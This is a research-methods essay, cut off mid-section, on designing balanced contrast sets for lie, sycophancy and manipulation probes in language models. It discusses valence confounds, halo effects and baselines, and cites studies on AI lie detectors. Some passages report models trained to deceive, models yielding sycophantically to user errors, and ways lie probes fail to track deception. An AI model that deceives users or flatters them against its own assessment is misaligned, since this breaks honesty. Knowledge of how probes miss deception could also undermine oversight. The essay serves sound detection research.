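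Jayabahu demonstrated the problem with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. So with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing well until it deceived rivals every time, and then trained a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. On rival trials, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006.

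On rival trials the required answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit is the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together found the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, in the same layer and on the same trials. The true bit was therefore still present in that layer, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. Training on ally trials alone had not determined whether the first probe measured the true bit or the required answer.

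Separating the labels may not explain the whole result, because the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may just read a copy of it. A second result is more relevant to contrast sets. Jayabahu varied the system prompt of Llama-3.1-8B and, for one variant, compared a probe trained on it with one trained on a reference prompt. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but on the rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A researcher who tests a lie probe only on malicious lies and kind truths could have either sort of probe without knowing which.

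Computing the direction differently does not fix the problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors that were supposed to capture reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another. The model's failures were concentrated in one class of answers, so the vectors captured a preference for an answer label instead. Vectors from principal component analysis had the same problem. The remedies it lists are to balance successes and failures within each class, to project out the direction of the answer labels, and to swap the labels. For lies, balancing means adding reversed items. Mueller and colleagues note that even a couple of exceptions can in theory be enough to separate two concepts, but this assumes an ideal method. With a difference of means, a couple of kind lies among a hundred malicious ones would leave φ close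 to 1.

### Balanced labels, unbalanced goodness

Equal numbers in the four cells make the labels uncorrelated. They don't make the lies as good as the truths, because people may judge a kind lie to be less good than a kind truth, and a hurtful lie to be worse than a hurtful truth. Suppose that people rate the items from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good), and that the cells average as follows:

| | Kind | Hurtful | Average |
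|---|---|---|---|
| Truths | +2.5 | −1.0 | +0.75 |
| Lies | +1.0 | −2.5 | −0.75 |

After crossing, the lies are still rated 1.5 points worse than the truths. This remaining difference in rated goodness between items with and without the trait is called the residual valence. Kind and hurtful items differ by 3.5 points. If activations shift in proportion to the ratings, the effective φ is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, and with the same lengths for T and V as before, the cosine is about 0.65. So this set does as badly as one in which 71% of the lies and 29% of the truths are bad, even though its labels are perfectly balanced.

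In this example the direction also fails on reversed items. On a scale where a hurtful lie and a kind truth are 100 apart, a kind lie and a hurtful truth are less than 1 apart.

Part of the gap may come from careless writing, for instance if the kind lies do less good than the kind truths. Part may also come from the raters' view that lying is wrong in itself. Asking raters specifically about the chosen kind of valence, such as the effect on the listener, should reduce this second part, because a rater who judges only that effect has no reason to mark down a lie that comforted someone. There are several ways to shrink any gap that remains.

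Matching is the most obvious method. The researcher writes several times as many items as they need, collects ratings, and keeps lies and truths with nearly equal scores. This discards most of the items, and the scores of those that remain tend to regress to the mean. A kind lie with an unusually high rating is partly a better lie and partly lucky with its raters, so new raters will tend to score it lower, and they will tend to score a kind truth with an unusually low rating higher. If 60% of the variation in ratings within a cell reflects real differences between items, 40% of the original 1.5-point gap, or 0.6 points, will return.

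Sunkavalli (2026) encountered this effect with school essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Language models appeared to score weak essays much too high and strong ones much too low, but the same human scores were used both to identify the weak and strong essays and to measure the error. Sunkavalli therefore grouped other essays by one person's scores and measured the error against a second person's. The pattern held in two of four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in another. The equivalent for contrast sets is to select items using ratings from one group and measure the residual valence using ratings from another.

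Using more raters per item also helps, since individual ratings of valence can be noisy. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between raters for three collections of text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.72 for Facebook posts, 0.67 for literary texts and only 0.34 for a mixture that included letters, news and travel guides. By the usual formula for averaging, the average of ten raters who agree at 0.34 has a reliability of roughly 0.84.

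Another approach is to change the stakes. A lie that hides a woman from her violent husband gets a better rating than a lie about a haircut, so a writer can make the lies do more good to raise their ratings, or make the truths do less good to lower theirs. But if raters object to lying itself, a kind lie can only match a kind truth by doing more good. The lies will then involve higher stakes than the truths, such as a violent husband rather than a typing error, and the direction may partly reflect how dramatic the situation is.

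Weighting keeps all the items but counts some more than others. In the example, both sides average zero for overall goodness if the reversed items get 71% of the weight and the ordinary ones 29%. This loses little precision, since 100 items weighted this way give about as much as 84 unweighted ones. But the weighted lies are mostly kind and the weighted truths mostly hurtful. If the model's activations follow kindness and not overall goodness, weighting introduces an error as large as the one it was meant to correct, in the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.65. These four cells can't balance both kindness and overall goodness, so weighting depends on the researcher guessing correctly which one the model represents.

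One can also add a neutral middle level, with lies and truths that matter to nobody. For example, a traveler who is an accountant tells the stranger in the next seat that he is a dentist. In the model v is 0 for such items, so V and I both drop out. However, any disapproval of lying itself remains, and some traits have few neutral cases. It is hard, for instance, to think of a manipulation that nobody would mind or welcome.

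### What to use as neutral

Neutral texts have features of their own. Lyngbaek and colleagues compared average embeddings (vectors from a model that represents whole sentences) for negative, neutral and positive sentences. The neutral average lay to one side of the line between the other two, so the literary texts formed a banana-shaped curve. A direction from neutral to bad therefore differs from the direction from good to bad. The features peculiar to neutral texts do no harm if neutral items are equally common among the lies and the truths, because they cancel out. They don't cancel if neutral texts serve as the examples without the trait.

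A sentence can also be neutral in more than one way. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote two neutral versions of every sentence about a topic, one descriptive and one attitudinal. For a film, the positive sentence calls it wonderfully engaging, the descriptive version mentions watching it in the evening, and the attitudinal version reports having no strong feelings about it. For politics, the descriptive version mentions that people are discussing proposals, and in the attitudinal version the speaker is undecided.

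They computed the difference of means on some topics and measured what percentage of the same difference on other topics lay along that line. The table gives these percentages for positive sentiment and left-leaning policy, each against the two neutral baselines.

| Model | Sentiment, descriptive | Sentiment, attitudinal | Politics, descriptive | Politics, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 37 | 76 | 65 | 64 |
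| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 80 | 57 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66 | 93 | 59 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 88 | 62 | 58 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11 | 17 | 60 | 59 |

For sentiment, the attitudinal baseline gives a much more consistent direction in four of the five models. It removes one difference, since the speaker reports an attitude in both sentences, but the consistency may come from repeated wording rather than from isolating sentiment better. A phrase like "no strong feelings about" can go with any topic, and if it recurs across topics, it will shift the difference the same way each time, whether or not the phrase reflects sentiment. The political results fit this explanation, since both neutral versions there use stock wording that could follow any policy, and they do about equally well.

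A third set of sentences compares symptoms of depression with either their opposite or their absence. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction for symptoms captured 22% of the difference on new topics when the comparison was an opposite (someone whose hobbies "fill me with excitement and delight"), and 68% when it was an absence (someone whose hobbies had *not* lost their appeal). The persona-vector template specifies opposites, so its directions contain the first kind of contrast. The sentence with "not" repeats most of the symptom's words and adds a negation, which a direction can also pick up.

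For behavioral traits, the comparison text should contain the same sort of act without the trait. A truthful answer to the same question is a better comparison for a lie than a remark about the weather, which differs from the lie in much more than honesty. An answer of "I don't know" could serve as a second baseline. If the trait direction changes a lot when one baseline replaces the other, part of that direction reflects the choice of baseline.

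### Rating the finished items

To keep one judgment from influencing the other (the halo effect again), one group can judge whether the speaker believes what they say, while another judges how good or bad the item is in the chosen sense. The second group needn't know that the study is about lying.

Halo can also undo the crossing during filtering, which is easy to miss. Suppose a researcher keeps only the items that a judge scores as clear cases of the trait or its absence, and the judge finds kind lies less convincing as lies and hurtful truths less convincing as truths. If 40 of every 100 reversed items fail the filter and no others do, 62.5% of the surviving lies are bad, compared with 37.5% of the surviving truths. This raises φ from 0 to 0.25, the value at which the direction in the example stopped separating reversed items. It is therefore worth counting the cells again after every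 filter.

Language models can do the rating more cheaply, and they do not seem more prone to halo than people. Sunkavalli had models score several qualities of the same essays and measured halo as how far the scores rose and fell together beyond what the essays explained. On two sets of English essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of two trained human raters, although Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unsettled. Scoring each quality in a separate call cut the median halo across six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16.

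Several recent studies collect judgments separately for the same reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score one criterion at a time. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, scores sycophancy and emotional support in separate passes with separate prompts. For support, the judge ignores warm words and checks whether the reply still addresses the person who confided something, which helps separate tone from content. On new conversations, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for support, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people in the validation set was about 0.6.

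By contrast, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) asks the judge for warmth and valence scores in a single prompt and tells it to score them independently. The scores matched a psychology student's labels well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.94. This doesn't rule out a halo effect, because the judge and the student would also agree well if they shared the same one.

Models also differ in how strict they are. Sunkavalli's judges differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, and replacing one judge with its next version lowered the scores by 133 points. Constant strictness doesn't affect the residual valence, because it cancels when one subtracts the lies' average from the truths'. But if the model rates the truths before a provider's update and the lies after it, any change in strictness becomes part of the residual valence. The same version should rate the whole set, in random order.

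### Surface differences and authorship

Lies and truths can differ in more than goodness. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a difference of means can also carry topic, writing style and length, and that hidden imbalances can remain after a researcher has tried to balance these. A simple test is to check whether a classifier given only a text's length, or only which words it contains, can tell lies from truths. It should do no better than guessing. With 100 lies and 100 truths, chance moves the AUROC about 0.04 above or below 0.5, so a value of 0.53 is not a concern but 0.65 is.

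Length will often differ between cells, because a kind lie needs some explanation of why the speaker is lying. If the hurtful truths need a similar amount of explanation, the difference is between reversed and ordinary items, so it ends up in the term I and cancels in a balanced set. The difference is harmful when the lies as a whole are longer than the truths. The average lengths of the four cells are therefore worth comparing, in addition to the overall spread.

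Wording is easiest to control when a lie and a truth use almost the same words. Jayabahu's ally and rival trials differ in a single word. In the main version of the game, the model answers with a letter, and Jayabahu drew new letters for every trial so that no letter was tied to either answer across trials. In examples of ordinary conversation, a writer can keep the reply fixed and change only what the speaker believes.

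The probability a model assigns to each word, given the words before it, is a less obvious confound. A false statement that contradicts something earlier in the text will tend to get a low probability, so a direction that tracks improbable text would look like one that tracks lying. Researchers can check for this by comparing the average log-probability per token of the lies and the truths. If the lies are less probable, it helps to add some that are conventional things to say, such as praise for a dull dinner.

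Writing one text per cell for each scenario balances topics across the cells. All four texts from a scenario should then go in either the training set or the test set, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did with the versions of each topic. Otherwise a probe can do well on the test texts partly because it has trained on other texts from the same scenarios.

The last check is who wrote the items. If a model refuses to write the malicious lies, a researcher might write them by hand. Then half of the lies but none of the truths would be human-written, so the trait direction would contain half of the difference between human and machine writing. In *SV-Detect* (2026), the vectors for detecting machine-written text correspond to polished, formal and abstract words on the machine side and casual words on the human side. A lie probe trained on these items would therefore tend to classify casual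 writing as lying.

Which model wrote the texts may also matter. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models with assistant training recognize text they have generated themselves and react to it. If the model under study wrote the truths and another model wrote the lies, this recognition could be mistaken for a representation of honesty. Each model that writes texts should therefore contribute equally to all four cells. Alternatively, a single outside model can rewrite the whole set in one style. It may soften the hurtful items, so the ratings have to come after the rewrite.

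## Kind lies and blunt truths

Lying is probably the easiest of the four traits to cross with kindness, because white lies and blunt truths, the two kinds of reversed item, are common in ordinary life. They differ in both truthfulness and kindness, so a single scenario can provide one of each.

### One novel, four replies

Suppose Ruth has read her friend Daniel's novel and struggled to stay awake through the middle chapters. He asks what she thought of them, and she answers either "The middle chapters are gripping" or "The middle chapters are slow". The text also mentions one of two occasions:

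- The book is in print, and tonight he is reading from it at a party.
- He can still revise it, and next month he is showing it to some agents.

Combining the replies with the occasions fills all four cells. Kindness here means the effect on Daniel.

| | Good for Daniel | Bad for Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Before the party: "gripping" | While he can still revise: "gripping" |
| Truth | While he can still revise: "slow" | Before the party: "slow" |

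The speaker, her opinion of the book and the length of the text are the same in every cell. Each occasion appears with one lie and one truth, and with one good and one bad result, so the word "party" predicts neither label. The text describes Ruth's struggle to stay awake because stating that she found the chapters slow would use a word from the truthful reply. It also leaves out any statement that she lied or meant to be kind, since a probe could respond to those words alone.

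The two occasions follow a distinction that people make themselves. Emma Levine found that people approve of lies that prevent unnecessary harm, according to Chicago Booth. One person explained that if they were already out for the evening, an honest but negative answer about their looks would ruin the night. Levine also found that liars often consider a lie acceptable when the person hearing it does not, though the two largely agree when the truth would do unnecessary harm. Some of the raters should therefore imagine that they are Daniel.

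A designer can also use the truthful replies in a set for harsh criticism. "Slow" is equally blunt on both occasions but helps Daniel only if he can still revise. To complete that set, the designer would add a softened version of the same criticism for each occasion, such as "The middle chapters could move faster".

For lying, this square has a serious flaw. Ruth's lie is always praise and her truth is always criticism, so a direction built from these texts could simply track praise. Harm is balanced, but pleasantness isn't. The remedy is to keep the party in every text and change Ruth's opinion instead:

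| | "Gripping" | "Slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth struggled to stay awake | Kind lie | Blunt truth |
| Ruth stayed up all night to finish | Kind truth | Hurtful lie |

Now each reply is a lie in one cell and a truth in another, and each opinion is paired with a lie in one cell and a truth in another. To tell lies from truths, a probe has to combine what Ruth thinks with what she says, so the party version is better for building the direction. The two-occasion version is still a useful test because it contains harmful praise and helpful criticism, which the party version lacks.

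### Who gains from a white lie

White lies also differ in how they affect the teller. Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White Lies*, call a lie altruistic if it helps someone else at the teller's expense, and Pareto if it helps both. (Economists use "Pareto" for changes that leave nobody worse off.) If Ruth's praise means she must sit through a two-hour reading, her lie is altruistic. If it also saves her from an awkward evening, it is a Pareto lie. A review of such experiments, *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, adds two kinds of black lie: selfish lies, which help the teller and harm the listener, and spiteful lies, which harm both.

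People are much more likely to tell a white lie that benefits both them and someone else than one that helps the other person at their own expense. In *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?*, Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues (2015) assigned each of 1,212 Americans to a numbered group and let them report the number truthfully or lie. The truth earned them and a partner 10 cents each. In the altruistic version, a lie earned the teller 9 cents and the partner 30, and 23% of people lied. In the Pareto version, a lie earned both 15 cents, and 83% lied. Erat and Gneezy had found a smaller gap, with 43% telling the altruistic lie and 76% the Pareto lie.

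The participants then played a second game that measured generosity or cooperation. Among those who could tell an altruistic lie, the liars were more generous and cooperative than the truth-tellers, but among those who could tell a Pareto lie, the liars were less so. A Pareto lie can therefore be a sign of self-interest even though it helps the listener.

Harmful lies are usually selfish. If every kind lie in a contrast set is altruistic and every harmful lie is selfish, the teller's gain varies along with the listener's, and nobody can tell which of the two a model responds to. A designer can separate them by including lies with all four combinations of gain or loss for the teller and the listener, along with truths that help the speaker and truths that hurt the speaker.

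### How people judge the four cells

Psychologists have faced the same confound as researchers who build trait directions. Levine and Maurice Schweitzer argued that research on deception had mostly studied selfish lies, so its results might reflect attitudes to selfishness. They ran a series of experiments that varied deception and selfishness independently.

In the main experiment of *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014), a sender saw a number and reported it, truthfully or not, to a receiver who had no other information and usually picked the reported number. If the receiver picked the right number, the sender got $2 and the receiver nothing. If not, the sender got $1.75 and the receiver $1. Lying was therefore generous and telling the truth selfish. For other participants, the researchers swapped the payoffs so that lying was selfish and telling the truth generous. A computer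 sometimes replaced a true message with a false one, or the reverse, so that a generous choice could leave the receiver with nothing.

Each of 211 participants read about one sender and rated that person's benevolence (kindness and good intentions) and honesty from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

| Sender's choice | Benevolence | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Generous truth | 5.64 | 5.85 |
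| Generous lie | 4.97 | 3.91 |
| Selfish truth | 4.21 | 5.18 |
| Selfish lie | 2.91 | 2.42 |

People rated generous liars higher on moral character (4.80) than selfish truth-tellers (4.31), which is what a designer needs from reversed items. Only selfish liars scored below the middle of the scale.

But crossing didn't make lies as good as truths. On average, liars scored 1.01 points lower than truth-tellers on moral character, and selfish senders scored 1.50 points lower than generous ones. The residual valence was two-thirds as large as the difference the design created on purpose, a worse ratio than in the previous section's invented example. In a further experiment with 269 people, liars scored 3.62 and truth-tellers 4.64 when the lie had no effect on the receiver, which suggests that the gap remained because people took off about a point for the lie itself.

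The honesty column shows the kind of halo effect that can undo the crossing during filtering. A lie lowered the honesty rating by 2.76 points when the sender was selfish but by only 1.94 when the sender was generous.

The sender's intentions strongly affected the moral ratings, while the actual outcome had no detectable effect. This is a problem for the scenario with Ruth, which gives the likely outcome for Daniel but leaves readers to infer her motive. A designer who wants to vary moral worth should state what Ruth is trying to do in every cell, at the same length each time.

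In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) measured trust with money instead of moral ratings. Participants learned what a sender had done and then chose whether to keep a sum or pass it to that sender. In the online version, a passed dollar became $2.50, and the sender could return half or keep everything. The table gives the percentage of participants who passed the money.

| | Generous truth | Generous lie | Selfish truth | Selfish lie |
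|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 47% | 48% | 26% | 24% |
| Online | 66% | 71% | 28% | 22% |

By this measure, lying made almost no difference. Online, 47% of participants who knew nothing about the sender's choice passed the money, so generosity increased trust and selfishness reduced it. However, when the laboratory participants rated their trust in the sender, liars scored somewhat lower (3.05 against 3.46). Kind lies also reduced trust in another game, in which participants had to decide whether to rely on a person's word or check it.

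The size of the residual valence depends on the question raters answer. "Does this person mean well?" should leave less than "Is this person moral?", and "Can you rely on what this person says?" would leave the most, because it is about the trait itself. It may also matter whether raters are judging one remark or a general policy. Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2023) found in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* that people consider some lies ethical but still prefer unconditional honesty. An assistant answers millions of people, so the way it answers is closer to a policy, and raters may well forgive Ruth for a lie they would condemn in a chatbot.

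These results come from games played for a dollar or two, in which the lie was about a number or the result of a coin flip. Nobody's feelings were at stake, so the ratings for Ruth could be different.

### Grading lies and truths by degree

Ruth has more than two possible answers. "Not bad" is less flattering than "gripping" and less hurtful than "slow". A set that includes such intermediate answers can show whether a direction responds in proportion to the dishonesty. A model of polite speech from cognitive science can be used to grade these answers.

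Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, modeled a speaker whose listener asks about, say, his poem. The speaker thinks it deserves between zero and three hearts and can choose among eight remarks: terrible, bad, good, amazing, and the same words with "not". Each remark w has a total utility for a poem that deserves s hearts:

U = ω₁ ln P(s | w) + ω₂ E[hearts | w] + ω₃ ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

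The first term is for informing. P(s | w) is the probability the listener gives to the speaker's real rating after hearing the remark. The second term is for sparing feelings, and equals the number of hearts the listener will expect on average. In the third term, φ is the mixture of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to appear to have (unrelated to the correlation φ used earlier). This term is larger if the remark makes the listener infer that mixture. C is a penalty that rises with the number of words. The weights ω describe how much the speaker cares about each goal, and the speaker chooses remarks with higher utility more often. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (2025) describes a simpler version with only informing and sparing feelings, which is enough for grading items.

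The table applies those two terms to a poem that deserves zero hearts. The listener's probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Remark | Probability of 0, 1, 2, 3 hearts | Informing | Sparing feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.85, 0.13, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.18 |
| Not amazing | 0.35, 0.35, 0.25, 0.05 | −1.05 | 1.00 |
| Not terrible | 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 | −2.30 | 1.50 |
| Good | 0.02, 0.08, 0.60, 0.30 | −3.91 | 2.18 |
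| Amazing | 0.01, 0.02, 0.12, 0.85 | −4.61 | 2.81 |

For a terrible poem, kinder replies are always less informative, so the two scores are almost perfectly confounded. Varying the poem's quality separates them. If the poem deserves three hearts, the informing score for "amazing" rises from −4.61 to −0.16, while its score for sparing feelings stays at 2.81. This is the formal reason for changing Ruth's opinion while keeping her replies.

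A researcher could use all the remarks and their ratings, and fit the direction's scores to the two columns. Scores from a direction for lying should correlate with the informing score but not with the other rating, and scores from a direction for pleasantness should show the opposite pattern.

To get real probabilities, Yoon and colleagues asked 51 people which remarks fit which ratings. A researcher can also ask the model under study. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same stories with a rating of one to five stars, and asked whether the speaker thought that, for example, the cake was "not bad". They then fitted the politeness model to the remarks that the language models chose. Telling the language models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both shifted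 the fitted weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions shift people's weights. A researcher can use such instructions to collect white lies and blunt truths in a model's own words, but must remove the instructions from the text that the probe reads.

A lower informing score can reflect vagueness rather than lying. "Not amazing" is true of a terrible poem and scores lower than "terrible" only because it is vague. The items with the highest and lowest scores are clear truths and lies, but somebody still has to check whether the speaker believes the ones in between.

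### A ready-made source of white lies

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models understand white lies, using 100 conversations in which somebody tells one. People wrote a short story for each conversation, consisting of a lie, the truth behind it and the real reason for telling it. GPT-4o then expanded the story in steps, while people selected the best of several versions. Three annotators reviewed each conversation, and no conversation got a majority of votes for removal.

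The stories are the most valuable part for a contrast set because they separate what the speaker says from what is true and from why the speaker says it. The researchers sort them into three classes of altruistic lies (preserving someone's imagination, soothing emotions and building confidence) and two of Pareto lies (getting out of social plans and hiding mistakes). Lies that hide mistakes need closer checking, because they may benefit the liar far more than the listener.

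The conversations are less suitable. They average about 33 turns of 33 tokens each, or over 1,000 tokens, and the lie takes up only a few of those. Characters leave so that the others can discuss the truth, and a probe could respond to that discussion instead of the lie. In some conversations the truth never comes up, so the reader has to infer that someone lied. Above all, the collection fills only the kind-lie cell. A designer would have to write hurtful truths, malicious lies and kind truths around each story, and produce the finished texts for all four cells in the same way.

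Models may also fail to detect the kindness. All nine models that Liu and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did much worse than people, especially at identifying the motives behind the lies. Newer models may do better. But if the model under study doesn't identify the motive, its activations can't reflect it, and a crossed set would appear to show that kindness has no effect. Asking the model why the speaker lied, before using the item, would help catch this problem.

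A designer who wants lies by real people could repeat the task in *Lying Because We Care* (Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis, 2017), which is close to Ruth's. Participants privately evaluated a poorly written essay and then gave feedback to its writer, so the task records both what each person believed and what they said. The study found that compassion made people more likely to tell kind lies.

### A probe trained on white lies

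In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe specifically on white lies, along with many other forms of deception. They put the same factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, after an honest or a dishonest system prompt in Gemma 2 9B, and trained the probe to detect which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so the probe couldn't rely on whether it turned out true.

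The 23 prompt pairs covered sixteen forms of deception and seven controls, such as jokes, role-play, ignorance and respect for privacy. Another 34 pairs were different wordings of the general contrast between honest and dishonest. For this kind of probe, the wording of the contrast matters far more than the technical settings. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%.

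The researchers tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a general honest/dishonest prompt | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best match for each collection, chosen afterward | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because the best result from 23 probes on any collection is partly luck, and one collection had only 54 answers. Natarajan and colleagues do report that matched probes often beat the baseline on synthetic data when the type of deception was known in advance. They also acknowledge that a probe may succeed because of a feature of its prompt unrelated to the intended type of deception.

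In the white-lie pair, the dishonest prompt requests "a pleasant white lie to spare feelings", and the honest prompt requests the plain truth "even if the truth is mildly negative". The pair therefore contrasts the two reversed cells, a kind lie and a blunt truth. In the notation of the previous section, φ is −1, so the difference of means is 2(T − V), whereas a pair that contrasts a malicious lie with a kind truth gives 2(T + V). If badness had twice the effect of lying, as in the earlier examples, the two directions would have a cosine of −0.6, and probes based on them would tend to disagree.

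The paper presents the white-lie probe's AUROCs only in a heatmap, but its appendix also compares the probes' scores with each other. The white-lie probe clusters with the probes for forgery and evasion, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.97. In these prompts, forgery means making up evidence to seem more credible, which few people would call kind. This is some of the best available evidence that a lie direction can be mostly about something other than badness.

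The evidence has a large gap, though. The model's answers in training were encyclopedia facts, which gave it no occasion to spare anyone's feelings. The request for kindness may therefore have had little effect on the activations, in which case V was small from the start. All the dishonest prompts also tell the model to depart from the plain truth, and the probes could be tracking that instruction. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the comparison with replies like Ruth's, where kindness and honesty conflict.

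Other research gives a reason to vary the types of lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to classify their own answers as lies or truths. The AUROC reached 0.95 on types of lies in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and surface similarity predicted which types transferred. Similarly, a set made up only of feedback on novels might produce a direction for false praise rather than lying in general. The kind lies should therefore include some that aren't compliments, such as a guest claiming to be full so that someone else can have the last portion.

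### True statements that mislead

Before the party, Ruth could also say "I've never read anything like it". This is true, and Daniel will probably take it as praise. It isn't a lie under the definition used here (stating what one believes to be false), but Ruth intends to give him a false belief.

Such statements can do serious harm. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) recounts the American court case of Samuel Bronston, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, but didn't mention his own.

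Berger tested whether probes trained on true and false statements would also flag misleading truths. Each of 97 questions had an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that contained nothing false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger trained and tested one set of probes on isolated statements and another on statements that followed a question. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged.

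| Model and format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, isolated | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after a question | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, isolated | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after a question | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B, isolated | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B, after a question | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The Llama results deserve the most weight because only those probes were accurate on ordinary true and false statements (about 90%, compared with 61 to 73% for the others). They flagged misleading truths less often than lies but far more often than honest answers. Berger suggests that false statements are easier to recognize as deceptive in a dialogue, so probes trained on dialogues may learn something about deception in general. A simpler explanation may be that probes trained on questions with fitting and unfitting answers respond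 to poor fit, since the answer about predators doesn't address the question.

Misleading truths should stay out of the training set for lying. Labeling them as truths would bring an intention to deceive into the group that is supposed to lack it, and labeling them as lies would contradict the definition of lying. They are more useful as a separate test. If they score like lies on the finished direction, the direction probably tracks the intention to deceive. If they score like truths, it is closer to tracking whether speakers believe their own words. The misleading answers in this test should address the question as directly as the honest ones do, and should include both kind and harmful cases.

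### Common faults

The most common fault is wording the kind lies more warmly than the hurtful truths. Writers tend to give the lies endearments and exclamation marks and state the truths plainly, so the two differ in tone as well as honesty, even if the effects on the listener are balanced. To prevent this, some kind lies should be curt ("It's fine") and some hurtful truths affectionate ("I love you, but the middle chapters are slow").

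Blunt truths often turn into insults. "The middle chapters are slow" is what Ruth thinks of the book, but "You can't write" is a claim about Daniel that she may not believe, so it is no longer clear that the item is a truth. Limiting the criticism to the work, and to faults the text has already shown she noticed, avoids this problem.

Some false statements aren't lies. If Ruth rolls her eyes and says "Oh, gripping", she doesn't expect Daniel to believe her, and an actor who speaks the line on stage isn't deceiving the audience. If Ruth has confused Daniel's novel with someone else's, her praise is false but sincere. Mistaking such statements for lies is a problem in practice. The baseline probe of Natarajan and colleagues often flagged harmless fiction. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies, and about a quarter of the labels changed. They also regard their labels for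 role-play as less certain. Ironic, fictional and mistaken versions of the same sentence are good additions to the non-lies, as long as they are equally common among the good and bad items.

Finally, a text can be about deception without being deceptive. Apollo Research, which developed the baseline probe, found that it fired much more on honest answers in scenarios about deception than on unrelated answers, and warned that it may partly detect the subject of deception rather than deception itself. Honest items therefore need to include the same temptations to lie as the deceptive ones. In the party scenario, Ruth has a reason to lie whenever she dislikes the book, and she tells the blunt truth when she resists.

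## Sycophancy in a neutral tone and polite manipulation

Sycophancy and manipulation are harder to separate from goodness than lying is, because tone is a confound. Sycophantic replies usually sound warm, so a direction built from them may respond to the warmth and miss a chatbot that agrees with a mistake in a neutral tone. Manipulators are often courteous, which helps them go unnoticed. For both traits, a designer has to vary tone independently of what the speaker is doing.

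### Yielding with and without warmth

To tell whether a model is fitting its answer to the user's views, a researcher has to know the model's own assessment, and can get it by first asking the question without a user opinion. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) counted a model as knowing an answer only if it gave that answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assigned it at least 2.7 times the probability of the runner-up. A model that passes this check and then repeats a user's mistake is yielding to the user, while one that fails may repeat the mistake out of ignorance.

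Suppose a user asks how much a 15% tip on an $80 bill is and says they think it's $15. The right answer is $12, and the model can calculate it.

| | Flat | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | "It's $15." | "I hope you had a lovely evening! It's $15." |
| Corrects | "It's $12." | "I hope you had a lovely evening! It's $12." |

The warm sentence is the same in both rows. It doesn't praise the user, because a designer may want to vary praise separately. The flat replies can open with a dull sentence of similar length, such as "This is the amount for your bill", so that the warm replies aren't always longer.

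The square crosses yielding with tone, but it has the same kind of flaw as the first square about Ruth and Daniel's novel. Every yielding reply agrees with the user and every correction disagrees, so the direction could simply track agreement. The remedy is to add a user who guesses right:

| | User thinks $15 | User thinks $12 |
|---|---|---|
| "It's $15." | Sycophantic agreement | Mistaken contradiction |
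| "It's $12." | Correction | Genuine agreement |

Now a probe can't identify yielding from the reply alone, or from whether the reply matches the guess. Writing a warm and a flat version of each reply gives eight texts per question.

### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

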